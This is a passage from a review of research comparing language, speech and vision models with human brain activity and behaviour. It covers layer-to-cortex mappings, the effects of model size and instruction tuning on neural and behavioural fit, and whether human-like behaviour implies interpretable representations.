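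Why the middle layers are better is less clear. One possible explanation is intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions a layer's activity varies along, regardless of how many units it has. The cross-lingual study found that intrinsic dimension did not track neural fit across layers. In contrast, *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino, 2026) found a strong correlation between the two in seven Japanese speakers who held conversations in a scanner. The two studies differ in language, task and models, so either result may be specific to its setting.

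Because the regression weights are chosen to fit the brain data, neural fit could also plateau while larger models' representations become less human-like overall. The regression can give little or no weight to anything a model represents that people do not, so a model could gain a lot of such content without losing neural fit. The fit would fall only if the model lost the useful information, stored it in a form that a linear regression cannot use, or had so many units that the weights became too hard to estimate.

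Raugel and colleagues predicted the model from the brain, which is a stricter test in this respect because content that has no counterpart in the brain recordings lowers the score. Their scores rose with model size and then levelled off, which suggests that the main dimensions of larger Pythia models match what MEG can detect at least as well as those of smaller ones. But they tested only 50 dimensions per layer, and a layer of the largest Pythia model has 5,120 units, so the test could have missed much of what a larger model adds.

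## Speech models and the human auditory cortex

Speech models start from sound, as human listeners do when they pick out words, whereas text-based language models receive written words. Researchers therefore compare speech models with the auditory cortex, the part of the temporal lobe that processes sound, as well as with the language areas. Larger speech models have so far predicted brain activity better than smaller ones, but few studies compare sizes, and how well a model predicts this activity also depends heavily on the sounds and tasks it learns from.

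### Learning from sound without transcripts

Self-supervised speech models learn from recordings alone, while conventional speech recognisers also need transcripts. Two widely used self-supervised models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, learn by predicting hidden parts of a recording from the rest, as *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) describes.

In wav2vec 2.0, convolutional layers turn the sound wave into one list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds. Twelve transformer layers then combine information from across the recording. Another part of the network assigns each short stretch of sound to one of a limited set of units. During training, some stretches are hidden, and the network must pick the right unit for each from candidates from the same recording. HuBERT instead predicts the unit directly.

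These models are trained without labels for where words begin or what they mean. But knowing which sounds make up speech, and which tend to follow each other, helps them fill in the missing parts of the audio.

### Which layers match which areas

In *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech*, Vaidya, Jain and Huth (2022) compared four self-supervised models: wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which learn by predicting hidden stretches of audio, and the original wav2vec and APC, which learn by predicting upcoming audio. All four were trained on the same 960 hours of English audiobooks, as was Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser that also used the transcripts.

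Six people listened to 27 stories, more than five hours in all, during fMRI. The researchers fitted encoding models on 26 stories and tested them on the remaining one, which lasted ten minutes. For comparison, they fitted encoding models using simpler descriptions of the stories, including the energy in each frequency band, how quickly the sound changes over time and across frequencies, the mouth movements that produce each speech sound, and static word vectors.

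Of all the speech model layers, the ninth of HuBERT's twelve transformer layers fitted neural activity best. Averaged over the whole cortex, it did almost as well as the word vectors, and within the auditory cortex it did better. The upper-middle layers generally fitted best, and the first and last layers less well. The best layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 outperformed Deep Speech 2, but Deep Speech 2 has a different architecture, so this comparison alone can't show that learning without transcripts is better.

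To find out what the ninth layer contributed, Vaidya and colleagues fitted encoding models to the layer, to a simpler description, and to both together. The variance that either one could explain is

shared variance = variance explained by the layer + variance explained by the description − variance explained by both together

Suppose the layer explains 10% of the variance, the mouth movements explain 6%, and both together explain 10%. The shared part is then 6%, and the mouth movements explain nothing that the layer doesn't. In the real results, the ninth layer accounted for the variance explained by the mouth movements and the acoustic measures, and for much of that explained by the word vectors. The first layer accounted for what the acoustic measures explained but missed part of what the mouth movements explained.

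Different layers of HuBERT also matched different brain areas. The lower layers predicted primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex, relatively well, while the upper-middle layers were better at predicting areas linked to meaning, such as the angular gyrus and the precuneus. This contrast between lower and upper-middle layers accounted for 57% of the variation in how well different layers predicted different voxels.

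*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023) found a similar order in a much more varied set of networks. In nearly all of the 15 networks that predicted brain activity reasonably well, earlier stages matched primary auditory cortex and later stages matched the regions around it. Shuffling the parameters within each stage removed this pattern, so the order depends on what the networks learn and not just on their architecture.

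The evidence supports the broad order better than any match between one layer and one area. Tuckute and colleagues found no clear difference in the best-matching stage among the three regions outside primary auditory cortex. Regression and similarity analysis also often gave different best-matching stages for the same region. The stages from one method explained only 21% of the variance in those from the other, although each method gave very consistent results across two groups of listeners.

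### How much speech a model needs

In *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*, Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) tested whether a realistic amount of speech is enough. They trained wav2vec 2.0 from scratch on about 600 hours of speech, which they consider roughly comparable to what infants hear early in learning a language. They then used the model to predict fMRI recordings of 412 people, who had each listened to about an hour of audiobooks in their native English, French or Mandarin.

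The trained model predicted activity in nearly all areas of the cortex, and did so better than an untrained copy. But Millet and colleagues did not vary the hours of training data, so their experiment shows that 600 hours is enough to improve neural fit, but not whether 60 would have been enough or 6,000 would have been better.

They did vary the kind of sound, keeping the architecture and the number of hours the same:

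| Training | Gain in average correlation over the row above |
| --- | --- |
| None (random parameters) | |
| Sounds without speech | 0.006 |
| Speech in a language other than the listener's | 0.002 |
| Speech in the listener's own language | 0.002 |

The last gain was tiny, though statistically very reliable because there were so many listeners. More than half of the benefit of training came from learning about sounds other than speech. In the upper temporal lobe, the untrained network reached 67% of the score of the network trained on the listener's language, and the network trained without speech reached 87%. A good fit in this region is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything specific to language.

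Millet and colleagues also trained the same network to label speech sounds, using transcripts of the same recordings. Its average correlation was 0.002 lower than that of the self-supervised version. This comparison is fairer than the one with Deep Speech 2, and it suggests that models don't need transcripts to fit neural responses. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* likewise reports that unsupervised speech models did at least as well as supervised ones, from the auditory nerve to the cortex.

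In a behavioural test, 386 other people judged which of two speech sounds a third one resembled more. English and French speakers were better at this with sounds from their own language, and models were better with sounds from the language they were trained on. The models were more accurate than the people overall, although the researchers suspect that some of the online participants' errors came from lapses in attention.

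### Training sounds and tasks

Some audio models predict brain responses poorly even though they do their own tasks well. Tuckute and colleagues tested nine models built for engineering tasks such as speech recognition, captioning sounds and separating voices, along with ten models they had trained themselves. They compared the models against fMRI recordings from 28 people who had listened to 165 two-second natural sounds. The baseline was a conventional model of the auditory cortex, a fixed set of filters that isn't learned from data. All ten of their own models predicted the responses better than this baseline, but four of the nine engineering models did not.

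The engineering models differ in too many ways for the researchers to isolate the causes of these failures, so they looked for them in their own models, which used two architectures. With both architectures, models trained to recognise words or speakers against background noise fit the neural data from both groups of listeners better than models trained on clean speech. People usually hear speech in noise, so the auditory cortex may have had to solve the same problem.

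The training task affected how well models predicted brain responses, even when the training sounds stayed the same. Models trained to recognise words or speakers generally best predicted the responses most selective for speech. Models trained to label everyday sounds, including many kinds of music, best predicted responses to pitch and music. A model trained on three tasks at once had the best overall fit. A single score for the whole auditory cortex can therefore favour one training task over another, depending on which sounds the listeners heard.

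*Better audio representations are more brain-like* (Pepino, Riera and colleagues, 2025) extended this comparison to 36 models, using the same recordings. A version of one model, EnCodecMAE, trained on 800 hours of music predicted brain activity considerably better than a version trained on 6,000 hours of speech. The larger amount of training data did not make up for its lack of variety, although the speech-only version may have been at a disadvantage because the 165 test sounds included music and everyday noises as well as speech.

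Across all 36 models, those that did better on six tests of speech, music and everyday sounds also had better neural fit, with correlations of about 0.90. Without the four models that did worst on the tests, the correlation was about 0.70. In the visual cortex, by contrast, better object recognition no longer brings better neural fit. Auditory models may later reach the same point, since vision models also improved on both measures at first. Half of the 36 models are versions of just three models, so the 36 are not independent.

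### Larger speech models

The main evidence on size comes from Antonello and colleagues, who repeated their podcast experiment with three families of speech models:

| Family | Parameters | Units per layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper | 8, 21, 88, 307 and 637 million | 384 to 1,280 |
| HuBERT | 95, 317 and 964 million | 768 to 1,280 |
| WavLM | 95 and 317 million | 768 and 1,024 |

WavLM is a variant of HuBERT trained on more data. Whisper is a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of recordings with text labels of uneven quality, so it is not self-supervised. Antonello and colleagues used only its encoder, the part that processes the sound, and the table counts only the encoder's parameters. They estimated the effect of size from Whisper because it came in the most sizes.

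Each tenfold increase in Whisper's parameters raised neural fit, averaged over the cortex, by about 32%, compared with 4.4% for the text models. Antonello and colleagues warn that this comparison exaggerates the difference. The smallest Whisper encoder has 8 million parameters, while the smallest text model has 125 million, so Whisper starts from a lower score and the same gain is a larger percentage of it.

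The difference remains when starting from a larger encoder. The 88-million-parameter encoder is closer in size to the smallest text model, and on the fitted line, a tenfold increase in its size would still raise its score by about 24%. This would equal the text models' absolute gain only if the encoder's score were less than a fifth of theirs.

The speech models also showed no plateau, possibly because they are narrow. The largest Whisper encoder gives the regression only 5,120 predictors, whereas the text models levelled off at around 30,000. But the largest encoder also has more than three times as many units per layer as the smallest, so width could explain part of the rise, as it did in the text models that Lin and colleagues tested. Antonello and colleagues did not test untrained speech models of each width, so the effect of what larger models learn cannot be separated from the benefit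 of extra predictors in the 32% rise.

The paper is not entirely consistent about where the gains occur. According to its introduction, larger speech models improved most in the auditory cortex and in higher-level areas. But its maps of individual voxels show relatively small gains in the auditory cortex, and the researchers infer that the smallest models already capture the most useful features of sound. The average for the auditory cortex still kept rising with model size. A slow, steady rise would fit both the maps and the average, but not the introduction.

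Even a large text model doesn't capture everything the auditory cortex responds to. When Antonello and colleagues combined Whisper, a speech model, with a LLaMA model of 33 billion parameters, predictions of brain responses improved almost only in the auditory cortex and the area that controls the mouth. Most of the improvement was in and around the primary auditory cortex.

Pepino and colleagues included larger speech and sound models but drew no conclusion about the effect of size. They tested EnCodecMAE with about 43, 87 and 261 million parameters, and Dasheng with 86 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion. Their results show that more training data does not guarantee a better fit to brain responses. Dasheng trained on 272,000 hours of sound, about 25 times as much as the standard EnCodecMAE, but fit brain responses less well. They suggest that Dasheng's training videos, chosen because sound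 and picture were closely linked, contained too little background sound such as rain or distant speech. The two models also learn in different ways, so the training data may not be the only cause.

### Sound or meaning

In *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023) tested whether speech models' good fit to activity in the brain's language areas is evidence that they understand what they process. They compared two speech models, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, with three text models, using fMRI recordings of six people who had both read and listened to the same stories.

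They first used a regression to predict a model's activity from simple properties of the stimulus, such as the number of letters, the energy in each frequency band, or which speech sounds occurred. They subtracted this prediction from the activity and fitted an encoding model to what was left:

remaining activity = original activity − activity predicted from the simple property

If subtracting the simple property eliminates the model's neural fit, that property alone could explain the fit.

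In the language areas, the text models kept most of their neural fit, but the speech models' fit fell to chance, even when they received up to 64 seconds of sound instead of two. In early auditory areas, the speech models did keep a significant part of their fit, so they capture something there that the simple properties miss.

Vaidya and colleagues had found that word vectors predict much of the brain activity that HuBERT's ninth layer predicts, and that a simple classifier can identify words from the model's upper-middle layers. These findings are compatible with Oota and colleagues' result, because a model can distinguish "cat" from "dog" by sound without representing that both are animals. Word vectors may also predict some brain activity because words differ in sound and length as well as meaning.

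However, the subtraction may remove too much. Speech sounds identify words, so removing information about sounds can also remove information about words. Removing pairs of neighbouring speech sounds lowered BERT's fit in language areas by 20% to 40%, even though BERT is a text model and receives no sound. But the text models kept most of their fit, so this problem probably doesn't explain why the speech models lost all of theirs. Differences in training data and training task might contribute, as Oota and colleagues acknowledge. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) proposes training speech models on brain recordings to add the missing information about meaning.

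The test included only one size of each speech model, and its version of Whisper has the 88-million-parameter encoder, the middle of the five in the podcast experiment. Larger encoders improved predictions relatively more outside the auditory cortex, perhaps because they represent more of what words mean, describe the sound more fully, or just give the regression more predictors. Applying the same subtraction to all five encoders, and to untrained copies of each, would help to separate these explanations. So far, the evidence that larger speech models predict brain activity better comes mainly from one experiment with three listeners and models of less than a billion parameters, and it does not show that they understand speech more like humans do.

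## What instruction tuning and preference training do to the fit with humans

Most of the language models compared with readers and brains were base models, but the assistants people use have also gone through post-training. Post-training tends to make a model worse at predicting what people do. It changes the fit to brain activity much less, and one study found a small improvement.

A base model's probabilities reflect what people write. After "The capital of Australia is", the model gives some probability to "Sydney" as well as "Canberra", because people make that mistake. Instruction tuning, preference training and reasoning training shift probability from what people would write towards what a good assistant should write.

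Instruction tuning and preference training usually make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi and colleagues report that the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-2 7B had a perplexity of 153 on newspaper editorials, compared with 76 for the base model.

### Twenty-six million human responses

The broadest test of behavioural fit comes from Binz and colleagues. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts that researchers contributed after a public call. It covers hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript records everything one participant saw and answered in a whole session, including the instructions. The experiments include gambles, moral dilemmas, economic games, memory tests and judgments about words. Binz and colleagues scored the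 models only on participants they had set aside for testing, up to 100 from each dataset.

The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, had an average negative log-probability of 1.557, which corresponds to a probability of about 21% for a typical response.

Binz and colleagues then compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions. For each experiment they calculated Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of the size of a difference:

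*d* = (average score of post-trained model − average score of base model) / standard deviation of the scores

A positive value here means that post-training made the fit worse. These are the averages over all experiments:

| Post-training | Average *d* |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction tuning | 0.11 |
| Reasoning training | 0.14 |
| Vision training, which adds pictures as input | 0.07 |

These losses are below a *d* of 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small. If the scores in an experiment had a standard deviation of 1, a *d* of 0.11 would mean that instruction tuning lowered the probability of a typical human response by about a tenth, for example from 50% to 45%. But the base model did better in almost every direct comparison, regardless of model family or size.

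An unfamiliar format is unlikely to be the reason. Post-trained models normally receive text with special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, and the transcripts had none. When Binz and colleagues added each model's usual markers, the fit got worse.

### Whether the models have only become more certain

Post-trained models often put nearly all the probability on one answer, whereas people's answers to the same question vary. Suppose 70% of participants choose option A and 30% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.61, while a model that gives A 95% has a worse score of 0.93. Both models favour A, so both would correctly predict the choices of 70% of participants.

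If post-training only made models more certain, a model's most probable answer should match the participant's as often as before. Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of options and found that post-trained models matched participants less often. Excess certainty may explain some of the worse fit, but post-training must also have moved some of the models' most probable answers away from the participants' answers.

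The fit with humans got worse in every domain, and most of all in reasoning and psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models predict people's responses to language well because they learned from human language. On reasoning problems, people rely on rules of thumb that lead to predictable errors, and training a model to give correct answers may remove those errors.

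In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found that post-training can also make models worse at predicting human decisions. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on more than 10,000 human decisions in multi-round games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation. The base model predicted better in nearly ten times as many comparisons as the post-trained model. But post-trained models did better on one-shot textbook games, on choices between lotteries, and even on the first round of the multi-round games.

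Their explanation is that post-training pulls a model towards normative answers, the ones a theory of rational choice recommends. This improves the fit with humans where people roughly follow the theory. But over several rounds of a game, people return favours, retaliate and adjust to what has happened, so the theory describes them less well.

The lottery result seems to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training worsened the fit in every domain, including risky choice. The transcripts in Psych-201 include the participant's earlier choices, even for simple gambles. If base models' advantage depends on that history, this could account for the difference, but neither study tested this explanation.

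### A gap that grows with each generation

The loss from instruction tuning has grown in the Qwen family. The average *d* was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting human responses over the same generations, so the instruction-tuned models could have improved too, but more slowly. The growing gap alone therefore does not mean that newer assistants are less human-like than older ones. The trend also comes from a single family, and its developers changed much besides the post-training between generations.

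Researchers often try to make a model's answers more human-like by describing the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues placed a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. This hardly affected the predictions, with changes ranging from a *d* of 0.02 for the better to 0.02 for the worse. It made little difference even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour. Such descriptions may still make a model's answers resemble those of a population, which is a different test from predicting individuals.

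Further training can improve the fit if it has a different aim. Centaur is a language model that researchers fine-tuned to predict participants' responses in Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On tasks not in its training data, it fitted people better by an average *d* of 0.28, about twice the loss from reasoning training. The standard error was 0.10, so the true gain could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.5. Some of it might come from learning how the transcripts are laid out, which would help on any new task in the same format. Still, Centaur makes it unlikely that fine-tuning always damages behavioural fit, and the training objective seems to matter more than fine-tuning itself.

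### Reading times after instruction tuning

Reading times give a less uniform result. Kuribayashi and colleagues computed surprisal with 26 models, seven of them instruction-tuned, and measured reading-time fit on the Dundee and Natural Stories corpora. In this table a higher score means a better fit:

| Model | Dundee, base | Dundee, tuned | Natural Stories, base | Natural Stories, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
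| LLaMA-2 7B | 10.33 | 8.97 | 6.41 | 7.07 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 9.44 | 9.13 | 5.44 | 5.93 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 8.21 | 8.67 | 4.51 | 5.60 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.08 | 11.18 | 7.61 | 8.54 |
| Falcon 40B | 8.53 | 9.06 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| GPT-3.5, first version | 9.93 | 9.35 | 6.45 | 5.30 |
| GPT-3.5, second version | 9.93 | 8.91 | 6.45 | 5.83 |

The base model for both versions of GPT-3.5 is GPT-3. Tuning improved the fit in eight of these fourteen comparisons and worsened it in six. Tuning worsened the fit of the LLaMA-2 models more consistently when the researchers replaced surprisal with entropy, which is the average surprisal of all possible next words, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

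The stronger evidence that tuning worsens the fit with humans comes from taking perplexity into account. Among base models of this size, those with higher perplexity, which predict text less well, usually fit reading times better. Tuning generally raised perplexity, so it should have clearly improved the fit, but it brought much less improvement than expected. On Natural Stories, for example, the tuned LLaMA-2 7B and the base model OPT 2.7B have almost the same perplexity, about 64, but their fit scores are 7.07 and 11.66. Across all the tuned models, both corpora and three measures (surprisal and two forms of entropy), 32 of 34 results fell below the line fitted to base models.

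*Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) trained language models directly on reading times. As their fit to human readers improved, the models became worse at predicting the next word. Instruction tuning causes a similar loss in prediction without a comparable gain in fit, so making a model worse at predicting text is not enough to make it fit human readers better.

Kuribayashi and colleagues suspect that preference training in particular lowers the fit with humans, because LLaMA-2 had it and Falcon, whose fit mostly improved, did not. But in their table, the first version of GPT-3.5, which had instruction tuning but no preference training, fit worse than GPT-3 on both corpora. The developers also used different data and methods, most of them unpublished, so comparing the models cannot isolate the effect of preference training.

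Prompting the tuned models did not make them fit human reading as well as the best small base models either. Kuribayashi and colleagues asked the tuned models to complete each sentence with simple grammar, or told them that people predict words less accurately than language models do. Some of these prompts improved the fit based on entropy. Asking the models directly which words would be hardest to read worked even worse. Their rankings correlated with reading times at between about −0.04 and 0.13, compared with 0.16 to 0.32 for surprisal from the same models.

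### Brain activity after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning looks better when judged by neural fit. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) compared eight base models from the T5 and LLaMA families with 17 tuned versions, ranging from 77 million to 33 billion parameters. It used three sets of fMRI recordings, from people reading short passages, listening to stories and reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Tuning raised neural fit by 6.2% on average, which would take a correlation of 0.200 to about 0.212.

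They also measured how well each model's word-by-word perplexity correlated with reading times from Natural Stories. The table gives both results for some of the pairs:

| Base model and tuned version | Neural fit, base | Neural fit, tuned | Reading times, base | Reading times, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-large, Flan-T5-large | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.303 | 0.145 |
| T5-XL, Flan-T5-XL | 0.183 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.113 |
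| T5-XXL, Flan-T5-XXL | 0.246 | 0.240 | 0.260 | 0.274 |
| LLaMA-7B, Alpaca-7B | 0.226 | 0.235 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
| LLaMA-33B, Vicuna-33B | 0.227 | 0.232 | 0.158 | 0.164 |
| GPT-2 XL, tuned on Alpaca data | 0.200 | 0.192 | 0.318 | 0.336 |

The 6.2% average gain depends heavily on T5-large. Its base version had a lower neural fit than a T5 model less than a third of its size, and its two tuned versions gained 17% and 26%. Without them, the average gain over the other 15 tuned models is about 4%. The five tuned LLaMA models gained about 2%, and both tuned versions of T5-XXL lost fit. All four sizes of GPT-2 also lost fit when tuned, but Aw and colleagues left them out of the average because they did little better than guessing on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

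Aw and colleagues suggest that some larger models gained little because they were already close to the noise ceiling. The estimated ceiling averages 0.224, and the base LLaMA models score between 0.220 and 0.227. Because models can score above this estimated ceiling, the measure is of little use for judging further improvement.

The researchers trained one copy of LLaMA-7B on 52,000 examples of instructions with replies, and a second copy on the same examples with the instructions removed. Neural fit rose in both copies but more in the first, so the gain came partly from learning to follow instructions and partly from the extra training text.

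Instruction tuning generally did not improve the models' correlation with human reading times. The correlation stayed the same or fell in half of the models, and it dropped by half or more in several Flan-T5 models. The Flan-T5 results are weak evidence about ordinary language models, because T5 learned to fill gaps in a text rather than to predict each next word. Aw and colleagues and Kuribayashi and colleagues also used Natural Stories before its maintainers announced the error in its reading times, so both results need checking against the corrected data.

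Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, found that tuning did not improve the models' fit to brain activity. They used recordings of about 50 people who read five science articles in an fMRI scanner while a camera tracked their eyes. From the models, they used each layer's attention weights rather than its activity. These weights determine how much information the model takes from each earlier word when it processes the current one. Readers also look back at earlier words, so the researchers tested whether the weights could predict both these backward eye movements and brain activity.

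Both kinds of fit rose from LLaMA 7B to LLaMA 65B, and tuned and untuned models of the same size did equally well. The results were the same when people listened to a Chinese audiobook and the models were LLaMA 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. When the listeners answered questions about the story, which is closer to what tuned models learn to do, the base model fitted brain activity better at 8 billion parameters and the tuned model fitted it better at 70 billion.

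Comparing tuned models with base models is cleaner than comparing models of different sizes, because tuning doesn't change the number of predictors in the regression. A layer of LLaMA 7B has 32 sets of attention weights and a layer of LLaMA 65B has 64, so the larger model gives the regression twice as many predictors. In a commentary on the study, *Larger language models better align with the reading brain*, Nastase (2025) points out that earlier work found a benefit of size even after reducing all models to the same number of dimensions.

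The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A 2% gain in the LLaMA models is small enough that Gao and colleagues could have missed it, especially since they used a different measure and different recordings. Instruction tuning probably has little effect on how well models of this kind fit brain activity, at least while people are simply reading or listening.

### How the two kinds of fit can move apart

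Behavioural fit depends on the model's final probabilities, but a regression on a whole layer can also use information that isn't reflected in those probabilities. Post-training can therefore worsen behavioural fit by changing how the model uses its internal information to produce an answer, without changing how much of that information a regression can recover.

Tuning could worsen a model's fit to human choices without changing its fit to brain activity. Suppose a model reads about a choice between a certain $50 and a 60% chance of $100, and one of its layers encodes both that people tend to prefer the certain amount and that the gamble is worth more on average. A base model might then assign the certain $50 a probability of 80%, and a tuned model 30%. If most participants take the $50, the tuned model fits their choices much worse. But if the layer is the same in both models, a regression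 from it would predict brain activity equally well.

Gao and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this account. Tuning barely changed the attention weights in most of the LLaMA models, although it made their predictions worse. According to the supplement to *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, the average prediction loss on the articles was 4.88 for LLaMA 7B and 5.38 for Alpaca 7B, its tuned version. The tuned models' attention weights changed when the researchers put an instruction before a sentence, such as a request to translate it into German. Recordings of people reading plain text would not show whether that change makes a model more or less like a person following an instruction.

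The account does not explain every result. In T5-XL, tuning raised neural fit by 9% but halved the correlation with reading times, so it must have changed the model's internal activity as well as its output. Neural fit can rise if tuning makes some useful information easier to extract with a linear regression, even as the output moves away from human expectations.

### Newer base models and larger base models

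Newer base models predict the responses in Psych-201 better, but larger base models usually predict reading times worse. These findings are compatible, partly because successive Qwen generations differ in training data and methods as well as size, while the reading studies mostly compared models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same text.

The measures also depend on different abilities, so the same improvement in text prediction can raise a model's score on one and lower it on another. In Psych-201, the text the model predicts includes the participant's responses. A model that is better at finding patterns in a transcript can use earlier answers, including the mistakes, to predict the next one. In reading studies, the model predicts only the words of the text, so knowledge that makes rare names easier to predict can worsen its fit to readers.

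Many of the experiments in Psych-201 come from published studies. Part of the improvement on Psych-201 may come from newer models having trained on more text about these experiments, including descriptions of what participants usually do.

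## Whether human-like behaviour means internal features people can understand

If models that behave like people also had internal features that people could understand, models might become easier to inspect as they grew more capable. This hope rests on three premises:

1. More capable models behave more like people.
2. Models that behave like people also represent the world as people do.
3. People can understand representations that resemble their own.

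Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, proposed a version of this argument as a hypothesis to test. Geirhos and colleagues had found that vision models trained on more data make more human-like errors. Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that such models might rely on the same properties of an image as people do, so people should find their features easier to understand. They also suggested that size might help for a reason unrelated to human likeness. Networks seem to represent more properties than they have units, which researchers call superposition, so a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A larger network has more units, so fewer properties would have to share one.

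The first premise holds only on some measures. As training compute grows, vision models confuse objects in ways more like primates do, but adding parameters alone hardly changes their error consistency with people. Larger language models usually predict people's reading times worse than smaller ones do. Even where behaviour becomes more human-like, the hope depends on the other two premises.

### Pictures that only the model recognises

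Two physically different stimuli are metamers if they produce the same response at some stage of an observer's sensory processing. For example, a screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light, which people can't tell from pure yellow light.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks. They recorded a network's response to a photograph at one stage of processing. Then they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the new picture produced almost the same activity at that stage. Later stages receive only what earlier stages pass on, so their activity matched too, and the network put the photograph and the new picture in the same category.

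Next, they asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. If a network ignores only the differences that people also ignore when they recognise objects, a metamer made from a photograph of a dog should still look like a dog, even if it doesn't look identical to the photograph.

Metamers from early stages closely resembled the original photographs. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance on those from the latest stages. This happened with all ten standard vision networks, five of which were trained on larger datasets, and with networks trained without labels. The result was the same for two networks that recognise spoken words, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

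Making a network more human-like in other respects often did not make its metamers easier for people to recognise. Training on stylised pictures, which increases reliance on shape, left the metamers just as hard to recognise. Across 26 vision models, people's recognition of the metamers did not correlate significantly with how well the models fit neural data, or with the models' accuracy on the distorted pictures from Geirhos and colleagues. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than ordinary photographs.

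Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers too, and they generally did best on the metamers that people recognised best. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these quirks.

A network can therefore name ordinary photographs as people do and still respond to noise as if it were one of those photographs. This is good evidence that similar answers on ordinary pictures don't imply similar representations. Someone who studies a late-stage feature using only photographs may also describe it correctly for photographs and never discover that a patch of noise activates it just as strongly.

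The test has limits. Researchers cannot make metamers for people in the same way, because that would require detailed access to a person's brain activity, so they cannot rule out that individual people have quirks too. Feather and colleagues doubt that such quirks are unavoidable, since changes in training and architecture reduce them in networks. The metamers are also unlike anything the networks saw in training, so a network might still represent ordinary photographs much as people do. Passing the test would also prove little, because a system that copied its input would pass.

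### Finding the model behind a set of judgments

Researchers often assume that the model that best predicts people's judgments also has the most human-like representations. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this inference in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using artificial judgments for which they knew the right answer.

They used an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and choose the one that least belongs with the other two. A public dataset called THINGS contains about 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 pictures of objects. To predict a choice, Avitan and Golan calculated how similar a model's activity was for each pair of pictures. The more similar two pictures are, the more likely it is that the third is the odd one out:

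probability that *a* is the odd one out = e^(*S*(*b*,*c*)/*T*) / (e^(*S*(*a*,*b*)/*T*) + e^(*S*(*a*,*c*)/*T*) + e^(*S*(*b*,*c*)/*T*))

Here *S* is the similarity of a pair and *T* controls how random the choices are. Suppose *T* is 1, a cat and a dog have a similarity of 3, and a hammer has a similarity of 1 with each. The hammer is then the odd one out with a probability of about 79%.

Researchers applied a linear transformation to the activity of each of 20 vision models before computing the similarities. The transformation stretches and mixes a model's units to fit human choices. Several models then predicted people's choices nearly as well as is possible given how much people disagree, and no single model was significantly better than all the others.

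Avitan and Golan then generated artificial choices from one of the fitted models, with as much randomness as real human choices. They fitted all 20 models to these choices from scratch and checked which one best predicted choices left out of the fitting. If good prediction identifies the right representations, the model that generated the choices should predict them best. They used each model in turn as the generator and repeated the procedure 30 times for each amount of data.

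With a few thousand choices, the right model ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. It ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 choices, which is more than many real experiments collect, and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million.

The mistakes were systematic. One version of CLIP was often the best fit for choices that another model had generated. In a larger set of 30 models, the best-fitting model had the same type of training (labels, pictures alone, or pictures paired with text) as the model that generated the choices only 73.7% of the time.

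Much of the problem seems to come from the fitted transformation, which moves every model's similarities towards the human ones and so hides differences between the models. The models it changed most were the hardest to identify from the choices they generated. When Avitan and Golan allowed less fitting, they identified the right model more often, but the models predicted human choices less well.

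In a real experiment, none of the candidate models is the human mind, so a good fit is even harder to interpret. But the problem mainly affects comparisons that first fit a model to human data, a step that error consistency does not involve. The study also does not show how serious the problem is for brain recordings, which provide many continuous measurements for each picture instead of one choice.

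### Whether people understand single units

Even if a model represented the world as people do, people might not understand its features, because they have no direct access to most of their own representations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) notes that people are aware of only a small part of what their brains do. Someone who recognises a friend's face, for example, can't report the steps that led from the light on the retina to the name. Neuroscientists have to work out by experiment what cells in the visual cortex respond to, as researchers do with the units of a network. Researchers therefore need to test directly whether people understand a model's features.

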